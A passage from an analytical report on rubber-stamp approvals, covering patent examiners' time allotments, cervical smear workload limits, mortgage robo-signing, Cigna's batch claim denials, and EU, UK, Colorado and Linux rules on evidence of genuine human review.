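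For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace.

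Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display (37 of 48 judgements correct) and 73% with the old one (35 of 48). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two additional correct judgements came from accepting right answers.

Participants' confidence rose most when they were mistaken. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. These figures are imprecise because there were so few participants, but they are a reason not to treat an approver's confidence as evidence of a good check.

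Yan found a similar mismatch between people's sense of control and their performance. A second group in that experiment wrote rules in advance for what the assistant could do, and mostly chose to have it ask them each time. This group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that reviewed every action, yet both groups reported feeling highly in control.

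## Patent examiners and cervical smear readers: review time cut and capped

Most reviewers in the software studies chose how fast to read, but others set the pace for patent examiners and cervical smear readers. The US patent office allots its examiners a number of hours per application and cuts that number when it promotes them. Federal rules limit how many cervical smears a laboratory worker may screen in a day.

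### Hours per application

A patent application describes an invention and lists claims, which define the exclusive rights the applicant wants. The examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and compares them with the claims. If a single earlier document covers a claim, the examiner can reject the claim for lack of novelty. If a skilled person could have reached the claimed invention by combining or adapting earlier work, the examiner can reject the claim as obvious. Obviousness usually takes longer to argue, because the examiner has to find the relevant earlier work and explain why someone would have combined or adapted it.

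An examiner spends 19 hours on average reviewing an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman (2017) in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who runs out of time without finding a proper reason to reject it must grant it. Examiners must also argue for a rejection but need to write almost no justification for a grant.

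The office sets the hours for each application by technical field and by the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale. Each promotion reduces them by roughly 10 to 15%, though the last two cuts are nearer 8%. An examiner who rises from grade GS-7 to GS-14 gets about half the original time. The office has hardly changed these allotments since 1976, apart from adding two hours to every application in 2010. Examiners can spend longer on one application and make up the time on another, but the office checks their output against a quota every two weeks.

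### The same examiner with fewer hours

Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million patent applications filed since March 2001 that had reached a final outcome by July 2012. They found the grade and experience of about 9,000 examiners from staff lists obtained through freedom of information requests. Their regressions gave each examiner a separate baseline, so the results show how the same person's decisions changed after a promotion, rather than comparing senior examiners with junior ones.

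The office granted 68% of the applications overall. The table shows the hours allotted in one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex, and how much an examiner's grant rate has risen since GS-7.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate (percentage points) | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
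| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners also seem to have searched less. Granted patents list the prior art found by the examiner and by the applicant, and the examiner's share averaged 55%. That share fell by 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by 2 after adjusting for experience. This is a crude measure of searching, and it covers only granted patents. Obviousness made up 45% of rejections on average, and its share fell by about 5 points with or without the adjustment.

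Frakes and Wasserman could not check the validity of so many patents directly, so they looked at whether the European and Japanese patent offices had allowed the same inventions. Those offices have similar standards to the US office but spend more on each application. The sample was 172,103 US patents whose inventors had also applied in both places. Of these inventions, 44% passed both foreign offices. Patents that an examiner granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to pass both than those granted at GS-7.

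A 7-point drop across all of an examiner's patents suggests that the additional ones were very weak. The published averages imply that, after adjusting for experience, examiners grant about 61 of every 100 applications at GS-7 and 71 at GS-14. If both foreign offices would allow 50% of the first group and 43% of the second, about 30.5 patents would pass abroad in each case, so the ten additional patents add none that would pass. This calculation is rough because the 7 points have a wide margin of error and inventions filed in all three places may differ from the rest.

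### Why this is better evidence about time

At Cisco and Lucent, a reviewer who kept finding defects may have slowed down because of them. A patent examiner's allotted hours change only with a promotion, so a weak application cannot alter them. Supervisors also generally assign applications at random within a unit of eight to fifteen examiners in the same field, so promoted examiners should not be getting better ones. Frakes and Wasserman tested this by checking whether the applicant was a large organisation and whether it had filed abroad first, two features that an examiner cannot influence. They found that neither changed much with the examiner's grade.

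Examiners are promoted at different points in their careers, which helps to separate the effect of reduced review time from that of experience. In the upper grades, grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down again. Examiners who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more had a grant rate over 5 percentage points lower than when they arrived. If examiners had become more lenient with experience, the rate would have kept rising. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to write better rejections, until the next promotion cuts their hours and sets them back.

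A promotion also raises an examiner's pay, but so do the regular pay steps within a grade, which do not change the hours or bring a steady rise in grants. The change in supervision is a more serious complication. Up to the ordinary GS-13 grade, a colleague with full signing authority must review the examiner's decisions. After the next promotion, examiners can sign the first letter to an applicant alone, and at GS-14 they can sign everything. The last two promotions therefore reduce both the time examiners have for each decision and how much their colleagues check it.

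But most of the increase in grants comes before that. By the ordinary GS-13 grade, the adjusted rate has already risen by 6.6 of its eventual 10.3 points. Supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks earlier, so examiners could have granted more because they were making less effort. Frakes and Wasserman reply that obviousness rejections, which take longer, fell most. That doesn't rule out reduced effort, since an examiner avoiding work would also cut the most laborious task first. Their better reply is that relaxed checks could explain the jumps and later declines only if supervisors loosened them at each promotion and then gradually tightened them again.

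Halving examiners' allotted time led to 10 to 19 more grants per 100 applications. This is the best evidence here that cutting review time changes what reviewers approve, although the office does not promote examiners at random and the study measures allotted hours rather than hours worked. The increase cannot be converted into a detection rate because nobody knows how many of the applications deserved rejection.

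Hurried examiners also seem to have granted more bad patents without rejecting more good ones. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, later research by Frakes and Wasserman found that applicants were no more likely to appeal rejections by examiners who were short of time. Other approvers under time pressure may likewise favour whichever decision requires no reasons, which on GitHub is approval.

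In 2001 the legal scholar Mark Lemley argued that longer patent examination might not be worth the cost, because few patents ever reach a court and the courts can strike out the bad ones. Frakes and Wasserman later estimated, according to Jotwell, that more examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in the costs of obtaining patents and litigation alone. They recommend giving examiners more time in a policy proposal for the Hamilton Project. Lemley's reasoning may still suit work where a later check reliably catches the errors that matter. A quick approval can be sensible there, provided nobody presents it as thorough.

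### How a laboratory screens smears

For a Pap test, a clinician takes cells from a patient's cervix, and a laboratory stains them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker trained to recognise abnormal cells, then searches the slide under a microscope. Federal rules (eCFR) require a supervising pathologist to confirm every slide on which the cytotechnologist reports an abnormality. Most slides called negative get no second look. A missed abnormality therefore resembles a flaw in work approved without comment, because the record shows only that one person found nothing.

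In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on "Pap mills", cheap laboratories whose screeners had an incentive to rush. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) quotes the pathologist Ann Moriarty on the abuses of that time, when some cytotechnologists were paid by the case or had quotas of over 200 slides a day. The *Journal*'s report helped bring about the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, and a daily limit on slides became central to the new regulation.

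### The federal limit

A person may examine at most 100 slides in any 24 hours, counting work at every laboratory that employs them, and must take at least eight hours over them. Anyone who screens for less time gets a proportionate limit:

maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 / 8

The rule therefore sets a maximum speed of 12.5 slides an hour, or at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for four hours may examine up to 50 slides. Robert Bredt, an inspector whom Paxton interviewed, points out that a laboratory with one slide a year could break the rule by screening it in four minutes.

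Laboratories must record how many slides each person examined and how many hours that took. Unlike GitHub's approval records, these figures are enough to calculate an implied rate, but laboratories don't necessarily calculate it. Bredt said he had never seen a laboratory catch a breach itself. The breaches he found with a calculator always surprised the laboratory, which then had to rescreen every slide the person had examined that day.

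Computer-assisted screening has made slides harder to count. Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System scans a slide and shows the cytotechnologist 22 fields of view, small areas where it has found suspicious-looking cells. A cytotechnologist who sees nothing abnormal in them may sign the slide out as negative. Otherwise they must search the whole slide. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the system in 2003 with a limit of 200 slides a day. Laboratories and inspectors then disagreed about how to count slides that needed both steps, until the FDA clarified this in 2010. The first two columns below follow CAP Today's *FDA guidance* (2010), and the others are calculated for an eight-hour day.

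| What the cytotechnologist examined | Counts as | Most slides in eight hours | Average time per slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields of view only | 0.5 slide | 200 | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 100 | 4.8 minutes |
| Fields of view, then whole slide | 1.5 slides | 66 | 7.2 minutes |

### Detection at higher workloads

Moriarty told Paxton that the numbers in the original limit were chosen "without any scientific backing". In her view, regulators should first decide what share of abnormal slides they want screeners to catch, then set the limit at the workload where screeners achieve it, which could be 40 slides a day.

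In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging System* (2010), Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues followed three cytotechnologists as they gradually sped up over three phases. Above 100 slides a day, the share of slides they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. The proportion of abnormal slides they were known to have missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, but not statistically significantly (P = 0.08). The fall in high-grade lesions, the abnormalities most likely to become cancer, was not statistically significant either.

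The study had only three workers. They all went from slower to faster reading, so a change in the mix of slides over those weeks could have affected the result. A second study, with three workers and the other approved imaging system, found much the same. In both studies, according to Elsheikh, most of the missed abnormalities were visible in at least one of the fields of view that the computer selected, so the workers had usually been shown the abnormality and failed to recognise it.

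Both studies counted every slide as one, but the legal limit counts many as half. The American Society of Cytopathology, whose recommendations appear in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, gives an example in which 20% of slides need a full search. For a worker who handles 100 slides, the legal count is 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 70. At that rate, the law would allow 142 slides a day, which is well into the range where accuracy fell in the studies.

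The society therefore recommends that a laboratory average no more than 70 slides a day by the legal count, and that nobody screen smears for more than seven hours. It calls the present limit extremely high. It also wants laboratories to search at least 15% of slides in full, or twice the share with abnormalities if that is greater, because people tend to do fewer full searches as their workload grows. A limit on slide numbers does not by itself stop them from saving time this way.

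The two workload studies point towards a lower cap, although some laboratory directors told Bredt that the existing one was arbitrary and that certain people might work better above it because they get into a rhythm. Ellis, Renshaw and Dudding (2012) note in *Individual estimated sensitivity and workload for manual screening of SurePath gynecologic cytology* that the evidence for individual workers is thin.

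New York has been stricter than the federal government, but that may change. New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) limits screeners to 80 cervical slides a day, which a laboratory director can raise to 96 for an accurate and experienced screener. In August 2026 the department proposed raising the general limit to 100 and removing the exception.

### Individual limits

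The regulation describes 100 as an absolute maximum that laboratories must not use as a performance target. Hologic (2021) gives laboratories a similar warning about the maximum for its imaging system. Each person's own limit is supposed to depend on accuracy. A supervisor sets it by having someone recheck 10% of the cases the person called negative, and by comparing the person's findings on abnormal slides with the pathologist's. The supervisor must reassess the limit at least every six months. But Bredt estimated that laboratories set the limit at the legal maximum for 95 to 99% of cytotechnologists.

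One reason may be that the recheck misses most mistakes. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* reports that a recheck catches only about 30% of missed slides when even the mildest abnormalities count, and none of those with more serious abnormalities. Most US laboratories that rely on rechecks report catching well over 95% of abnormal slides, but large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%.

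Suppose a cytotechnologist screens 8,000 slides in six months, 800 of them abnormal, and misses 160. A 10% recheck would include about 16 of the missed slides and catch about 5. Multiplying those 5 by ten gives an estimate of 50 misses and a detection rate of 93%, when the true rate is 80%. A colleague who misses only 80 would have two or three misses caught and appear to detect 97%. The supervisor would have to distinguish the two by a difference of two or three caught slides, which could easily be chance.

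Canadian and British laboratories get more realistic figures by having someone look quickly through the slides before the main screening. The abnormal slides found this way serve as controls for measuring how many the main screener catches. Lane (2011) discusses inserting slides already known to be abnormal in *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy*, which is the same idea as planting flaws in code.

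### Limiting how much one person may sign

The slide limit sets a minimum average time per slide, so a laboratory has less room to meet the capacity condition by making reviews less thorough. When more smears arrive than the staff can screen within the limit, the laboratory has to hire people, send slides elsewhere or let patients wait.

The patent office has more freedom to cut review time so that it can decide more applications. On a fixed budget, giving each application more hours means deciding fewer of them. Frakes and Wasserman point out that a backlog is easier to see and measure than poor examination, so the office may allow too few hours per application. In 2008 it described reducing waiting times and the backlog as its "biggest challenge".

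Naito proposes a different cap for institutions that receive AI-generated material from the public, such as patent offices and courts. It would limit how much work enters review in each period, measured by features that anyone can count. The number of applications alone would be a poor measure, since one may have three claims and another fifty. The half-slide rule is a simple way of weighting items by such features, but it also shows that a generous weight can double the number of items permitted without changing the limit.

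A binding limit on submissions stops them from increasing in number, which hiring reviewers does not do. In Naito's simulations, which used assumed growth rates, the proposed design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. Naito regards the design as a temporary measure.

The American slide limit has been in force for decades, so capping how much one person may sign is at least workable. Moriarty considers the limit one of the main reasons screening quality has improved since 1988. But its separate effect is hard to measure because laboratories also began reviewing old slides and monitoring how many abnormalities each person reported.

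A software project could write a similar rule using the benchmark of 200 lines an hour. The limit would be 1,600 lines for eight hours of reviewing, and proportionately less for shorter periods. A quarter of an hour would allow 50 lines, so the colleague who approved 600 in that time would have approved twelve times the limit. To enforce the rule, the project would have to start recording how long its reviewers spend reading.

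## When courts and regulators look behind the signature

Few organisations record how long an approver spends reading, so the figure usually emerges only when someone investigates. In 2010 a lawyer obtained such a figure by questioning a mortgage company's signer under oath, and in 2023 reporters found another in a health insurer's internal spreadsheets. European and American regulators now have tests for whether a human really reviewed a machine's output. The tests differ most in whether anyone has to prove that the review took place.

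### Mortgage affidavits

In many US states a lender must go to court to repossess a home. It can ask for judgment without a trial if an employee supplies an affidavit, a sworn written statement. Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, where he led a team that printed documents, filled in blanks and had them notarised.

One of Jeffrey Stephan's affidavits supported the foreclosure of Nicole Bradbury's house in Maine. In it, he swore that the loan records were in his custody and control and that a true copy of the loan note was attached. Bradbury's volunteer lawyer, Thomas Cox, questioned him in June 2010. According to the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan checked the principal, interest, late charges and escrow against the company's computer system. He also looked at the borrower's name, the due date and whether he had authority to sign. He did not read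 the other paragraphs or check that the exhibits were attached, and he did not appear before the notary.

Stephan estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day, and that an affidavit of this kind took him five to ten minutes. Even at five minutes each, 400 documents would take about 33 hours. Signing 400 in an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each.

Six months earlier, in the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009) for a Florida case, Stephan had put the number at roughly 10,000 documents a month. The ABA Journal reported that this gave him 1.5 minutes per document, but that pace would require a 250-hour working month. In a month of 21 eight-hour days, he would have had about one minute per document.

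These averages cover everything he signed, including deeds and mortgage assignments that may have needed only a few seconds. At five minutes each, he could have handled 96 affidavits in a day if he signed nothing else, and neither deposition gives the number of affidavits among the 400. He therefore could not have spent five minutes on every document, but the averages don't show how long he spent on Bradbury's. His own account of what he read is better evidence. He checked the amount owed, which was relevant, but he swore to a good deal more.

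Many people handled each document, but they added little checking. Stephan agreed in Florida that he took documents at face value because his team had checked them, but he also said that his team did not verify the information in the computer system and relied on the outside lawyers who prepared the documents. Those lawyers needed the affidavit because someone at GMAC was supposed to confirm the facts. Stephan kept no log of what he signed, so without the depositions an outsider would have had little data for any calculation.

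GMAC called the focus on its defective paperwork a "dodge", and a careless affidavit doesn't show that the borrower owes nothing. The ABA Journal's *Humble Maine Home, Ex-Lender Lawyer at Epicenter of Storm Over Defective Docs* reports that the judge still refused to grant the foreclosure without a trial and ordered GMAC to pay Cox $27,000, though he did not find the company in contempt. International Business Times' *GMAC showed bad faith in Maine foreclosure* reports that he was particularly troubled because a Florida court had ordered GMAC in 2006 to improve its procedures.

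GMAC halted foreclosures in 23 states, and other lenders turned out to have used "robo-signers" too. In 2012 five large mortgage companies, including GMAC's parent, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. It required affidavits to rest on the signer's personal knowledge, which could come from reviewing the company's records, and prohibited paying staff by volume in ways that encourage haste. The pay rule would not have affected Stephan, since he testified that his pay did not depend on how many documents he signed.

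### Claim denials at Cigna

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on how the insurer Cigna denied certain medical claims. Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna had a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. An algorithm flagged claims that did not match the list, and former employees said the company's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

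Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022.

The figure for that doctor gives a rough upper limit on the average time per claim, independent of the 1.2 seconds. Two months contain about 40 working days, or 320 hours. A doctor who did nothing else in that time would have had 9.5 seconds per claim. Spending five minutes on each would have taken over 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

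Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happened after patients had received the care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, which former doctors said were counts of denials.

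Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, defended it more frankly to ProPublica. He said the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that having doctors review each one would be an "administrative hassle". If a written rule settles a claim, a doctor may have little to add by reading the file, but a letter signed by a medical director still gives the patient the impression that a doctor judged the case. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received such a letter declaring his $350 vitamin D test medically unnecessary. He appealed twice, and an independent reviewer eventually found the test justified.

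One reversal is not enough to show how often the denials were wrong. Appeals in general could not have shown it either, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

Nobody read the files because review was expensive. Former executives said an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. At those prices, a proper review would have cost more than paying the claim. Cigna had previously paid for the test without review, and the list let it deny claims the same way.

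Two members of Cigna health plans sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they alleged that Cigna had violated a state requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed, but did not decide whether the denials were lawful.

### "Solely automated" decisions in Europe

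Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention. Because of the word "solely", a decision with real human involvement falls outside the article, so organisations have a reason to put a person somewhere in the process.

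Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities try to exclude token reviewers. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. When the organisation assesses the risks of the processing, it should also record how far people are involved and at what stage. This record describes the process in general and need not show what a reviewer read in an individual case.

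The leading judgment concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank refused someone credit after receiving such a score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that the person would otherwise have no protection, because the agency would claim to have decided nothing and the bank could not explain the score. A bank employee's signature on the refusal therefore doesn't necessarily make the decision a human one, and it matters less than how strongly the employee relied on the score.

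In April 2023, a Dutch appeal court examined how far Uber's employees had been involved in decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said a team of employees had taken part, but the court found that it had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. Uber therefore lost this point without the drivers having to prove that nobody had reviewed the decisions.

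The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement". Under the UK regulator's guidance on AI and data protection, meaningful involvement requires reviewers to weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and any additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated.

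The second half of that condition is important. Routine agreement alone proves as little here as the 97% approval rate did for permission prompts.

### Oversight by design in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

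An organisation could meet nearly all of these requirements without anyone examining a particular output. For example, a system may have a clear display, a working override button and a trained operator who presses "accept" every two seconds. A regulator could reasonably object that this isn't effective oversight, but the article sets no minimum review time and requires no record of what the operator read. The Act does require the system to keep automatic logs, and someone might be able to use them to calculate how quickly the operator accepted outputs.

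The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the Act waives this for some police and border uses. Requiring separate verification makes it harder for the second person to rely on the first.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

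### When Colorado presumes that a score mattered

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before the first version took effect. The new law covers decisions about individuals in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. It applies if an automated system's output "materially influences" the decision. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), this means the output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome.

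Rules that the state's Attorney General adopted on 19 November 2026 make it harder for an employer to claim that a score had no such effect because a manager made the final choice. Rule 6.2, as quoted in Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), presumes material influence if the system produces something like a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process".

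Under Rule 6.3, the employer can rebut it with evidence that whoever made the decision independently examined substantial information besides the system's output. The employer can also show that this person had the time reasonably necessary and the authority to conduct their own review, as well as expertise in the subject. A decision that was inconsistent with the system's output is also relevant evidence.

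In the rule's hiring example, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The state still presumes that the score influenced the decision, but the manager can probably rebut this "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". A manager who simply hires the top-ranked candidate has no such evidence.

The estimate used for code can also help show whether a manager had the reasonable time the rule requires. Suppose 30 candidates each submit work samples that take 20 minutes to read, for a total of ten hours. If the manager's calendar has two hours for reading them, the manager could have examined at most a fifth of the material at that pace, and the employer would need to explain the difference. The rule doesn't set a number of minutes per candidate, so both sides would have to argue about whether 20 minutes is the right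 estimate.

Evidence that a manager reviewed the finalists may not show that anyone reviewed the other applicants. If 200 people apply and the manager interviews only the five with the highest scores, the interviews are good evidence that the manager independently reviewed those five. The other 195, who are the ones likely to complain, were rejected because of their scores. Each rejection is a decision about one person, so the sensible reading is that the employer needs evidence of review for each person rejected.

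A decision that goes against the score is useful evidence in that case but a weaker sign of independence in general. Employers could produce such decisions by occasionally overruling the system for no good reason, and a manager who always agrees with a good system may still have read every file.

The words "before or during" suggest the simple precaution of deciding before looking at the score. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026), an August draft of the rules would have let employers rebut the presumption with a judgement recorded before seeing the output. Ghanem recommends the same order for anyone checking a machine. Deciding first gives the employer a record that the score cannot have influenced, provided nobody revises the judgement later.

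This precaution doesn't close one gap in the statute. The text published by the Colorado General Assembly excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. If a manager reads only an AI summary of each interview, the statute may therefore not cover the tool, even though the summary determines what the manager knows about the candidate. The summary could narrow the manager's attention, much as the AI's comments narrowed reviewers' attention in Tufano's experiment.

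### Reviews that follow a rejection

If a covered system influenced a rejection, the employer must send the candidate an explanation within 30 days. A candidate who then asks for a human review should get confirmation within 10 days and a result within 45. Staney reports that AI "may not assist" in this second review, which makes it a better check than most arrangements in the software studies, where the reviewer often begins with the machine's account. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the August draft required organisations to provide such a review only where it was commercially reasonable, with a stricter presumption for severe denials of basic needs.

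Businesses objected to the cost and the timetable. AFSA (2026), an association of consumer lenders, argued that two months or less was too short to set up reviews with qualified, trained staff, access to primary evidence, and documentation. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months and a narrower presumption. The objection about staff has some force, because organisations must find the reviewers' hours themselves. But an organisation that needs many months to arrange qualified reviewers presumably wasn't reviewing its decisions this way before.

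The rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though they were not yet final in early December. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and businesses get 60 days to correct a violation. A court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Nobody can say yet how much evidence will be enough. If an employer loses the argument about influence, the law's duties apply to its system, but that doesn't mean the employer discriminated.

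### Evidence of review and the possibility of review

California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day, use a different test. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the rules don't apply to a business if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

| Rule | Time | Access to evidence | Competence | Authority to disagree | Records |
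|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, with guidelines | No minimum | All relevant data | Required | To change the decision | General account of human involvement |
| UK regulator's guidance | No minimum | All available input data and other factors | Required | To go against the recommendation | Ability to show genuine assessment |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No minimum | What is needed to interpret the output | Competence and training | To override or stop the system | Automatic system logs |
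| California | No minimum | Output and other relevant information | Able to interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | Not part of the test |
| Colorado | "Reasonably necessary" | Substantial information besides the output | Subject expertise | To conduct an independent review | Evidence needed to rebut the presumption |

Colorado most directly requires evidence that a review took place, and the UK guidance comes close to doing so. The GDPR and California tests require that the reviewer actually considered the information, but it is up to a court or regulator to demand proof, as the Dutch court did. Apart from its rule for biometric matches, Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires that people be able to carry out a review.

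Cigna's medical directors show why the difference matters. They were qualified doctors, and their signatures determined whether the company paid. If they were also free to open a patient's file and reject the algorithm's suggestion, they had the competence, access and authority that most of these tests require. But they lacked the time to review files, and apparently no one expected them to. They could have passed a test of whether review was possible, but would have failed one that required evidence of time spent on information beyond the algorithm's suggestion.

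No rule in the table limits reviewers' workload, unlike the federal limit for people who screen cervical smears, and none requires an organisation to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. An employer could measure this by adding a few deliberately wrong scores to the list and checking whether managers notice them, as long as it corrects the scores before anyone loses a job offer.

Colorado's August draft called for organisations to tell people what the human reviewer's role had been. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gave the example of a landlord who uses a system to set security deposits and tells the applicant that an employee reviews the score and the information that went into it. The draft would require this statement to be accurate and not misleading, but the same wording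 could describe an employee who spent two seconds on the file or one who spent twenty minutes. Auditors, by contrast, use different wording for different depths of review.

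## Signatures that state their scope

Some software projects also word signatures differently depending on what the signer did. The developers of Linux, the operating system core used on most servers and all Android phones, have several kinds of signature for the same change.

### Tags on a Linux patch

Linux developers email each other proposed changes, called patches. People who write, forward, test or approve a patch can add a line with their name to its description. These lines, called tags, become part of the project's permanent history. The table follows the definitions in *Submitting patches*, part of the Linux kernel documentation.

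| Tag | What the person asserts | What the tag leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | They wrote the patch or have the right to pass it on under an open-source licence | Whether they reviewed it |
| Acked-by | They have at least reviewed the patch and accept it | Whether they mean all of it or only the part that affects their own code |
| Reviewed-by | They carried out a technical review and know of no issue that argues against including the patch | How much they read, and whether the patch works |
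| Tested-by | They tested the patch successfully in some environment | How it behaves elsewhere |

A Signed-off-by line certifies where the code came from. Despite its name, it does not mean that anyone approved the code. Each maintainer who forwards a patch adds another of these lines, so a patch could arrive with four of them without having been reviewed.

Reviewed-by is the closest equivalent to an approval on GitHub. The reviewer also states that they sent any concerns to the author and are satisfied with the response. They do not guarantee that the patch will "achieve its stated purpose or function properly in any given situation". This is a sensible limit, given how many planted flaws reviewers miss. But the number of issues a reviewer knows of depends on how hard they looked. The statement sets no minimum effort, so the colleague who spent 15 minutes on 600 lines could sign it in good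 faith.

If a patch affects several areas of the kernel, an Acked-by from one area's maintainer usually covers only that area, and readers who are unsure have to look up the original emails. A later documentation change by the developer Miguel Ojeda lets people add an optional short note after their name, such as "As primary user", to say in what capacity they approve.

The project also has a Cc tag for someone who had the opportunity to comment and didn't, so that person doesn't have to be listed as an approver. If an author changes a patch substantially after review, they should remove the Reviewed-by and Tested-by tags that may no longer apply.

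Developers don't always keep to these distinctions. In Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, a July 2026 email thread about an eight-line documentation change, one developer replied "LGTM" (looks good to me) and another said he was fine with either version. Both added Reviewed-by, though their replies sound more like an Acked-by. This hardly matters for eight lines, which anyone could read in a minute, but a later reader sees only the tag.

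### Patches written with AI

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding Signed-off-by tags, because only a human can legally certify the origin of the code. The submitter must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it, then adds their own Signed-off-by. The certificate behind that tag doesn't mention reviewing, so the patch includes no statement that the submitter did the required review.

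For part of 2026 the project also asked contributors to disclose AI help with an Assisted-by tag, which originally named the assistant and the model version. Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), because naming models advertised companies' products and gave reviewers little useful information. Corbet noted when he circulated the proposal that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags. Another developer suggested listing what the model had done, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". That would have been more useful, since a reviewer has reason to be wary of tests written by the same AI as the code.

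Maintainers soon decided to drop the shorter tag, at a meeting in Prague on 8 October, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 changes in the upcoming Linux version carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors did not know about the requirement, and others ignored it on purpose.

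When contributors often leave out the tag for AI use, a missing tag is weak evidence that a change was human-written. Suppose 50 of every 100 changes involved AI, but only 10 were tagged, all accurately. A maintainer who treated the untagged changes as human-written would be wrong about 40 of the remaining 90, or 44%.

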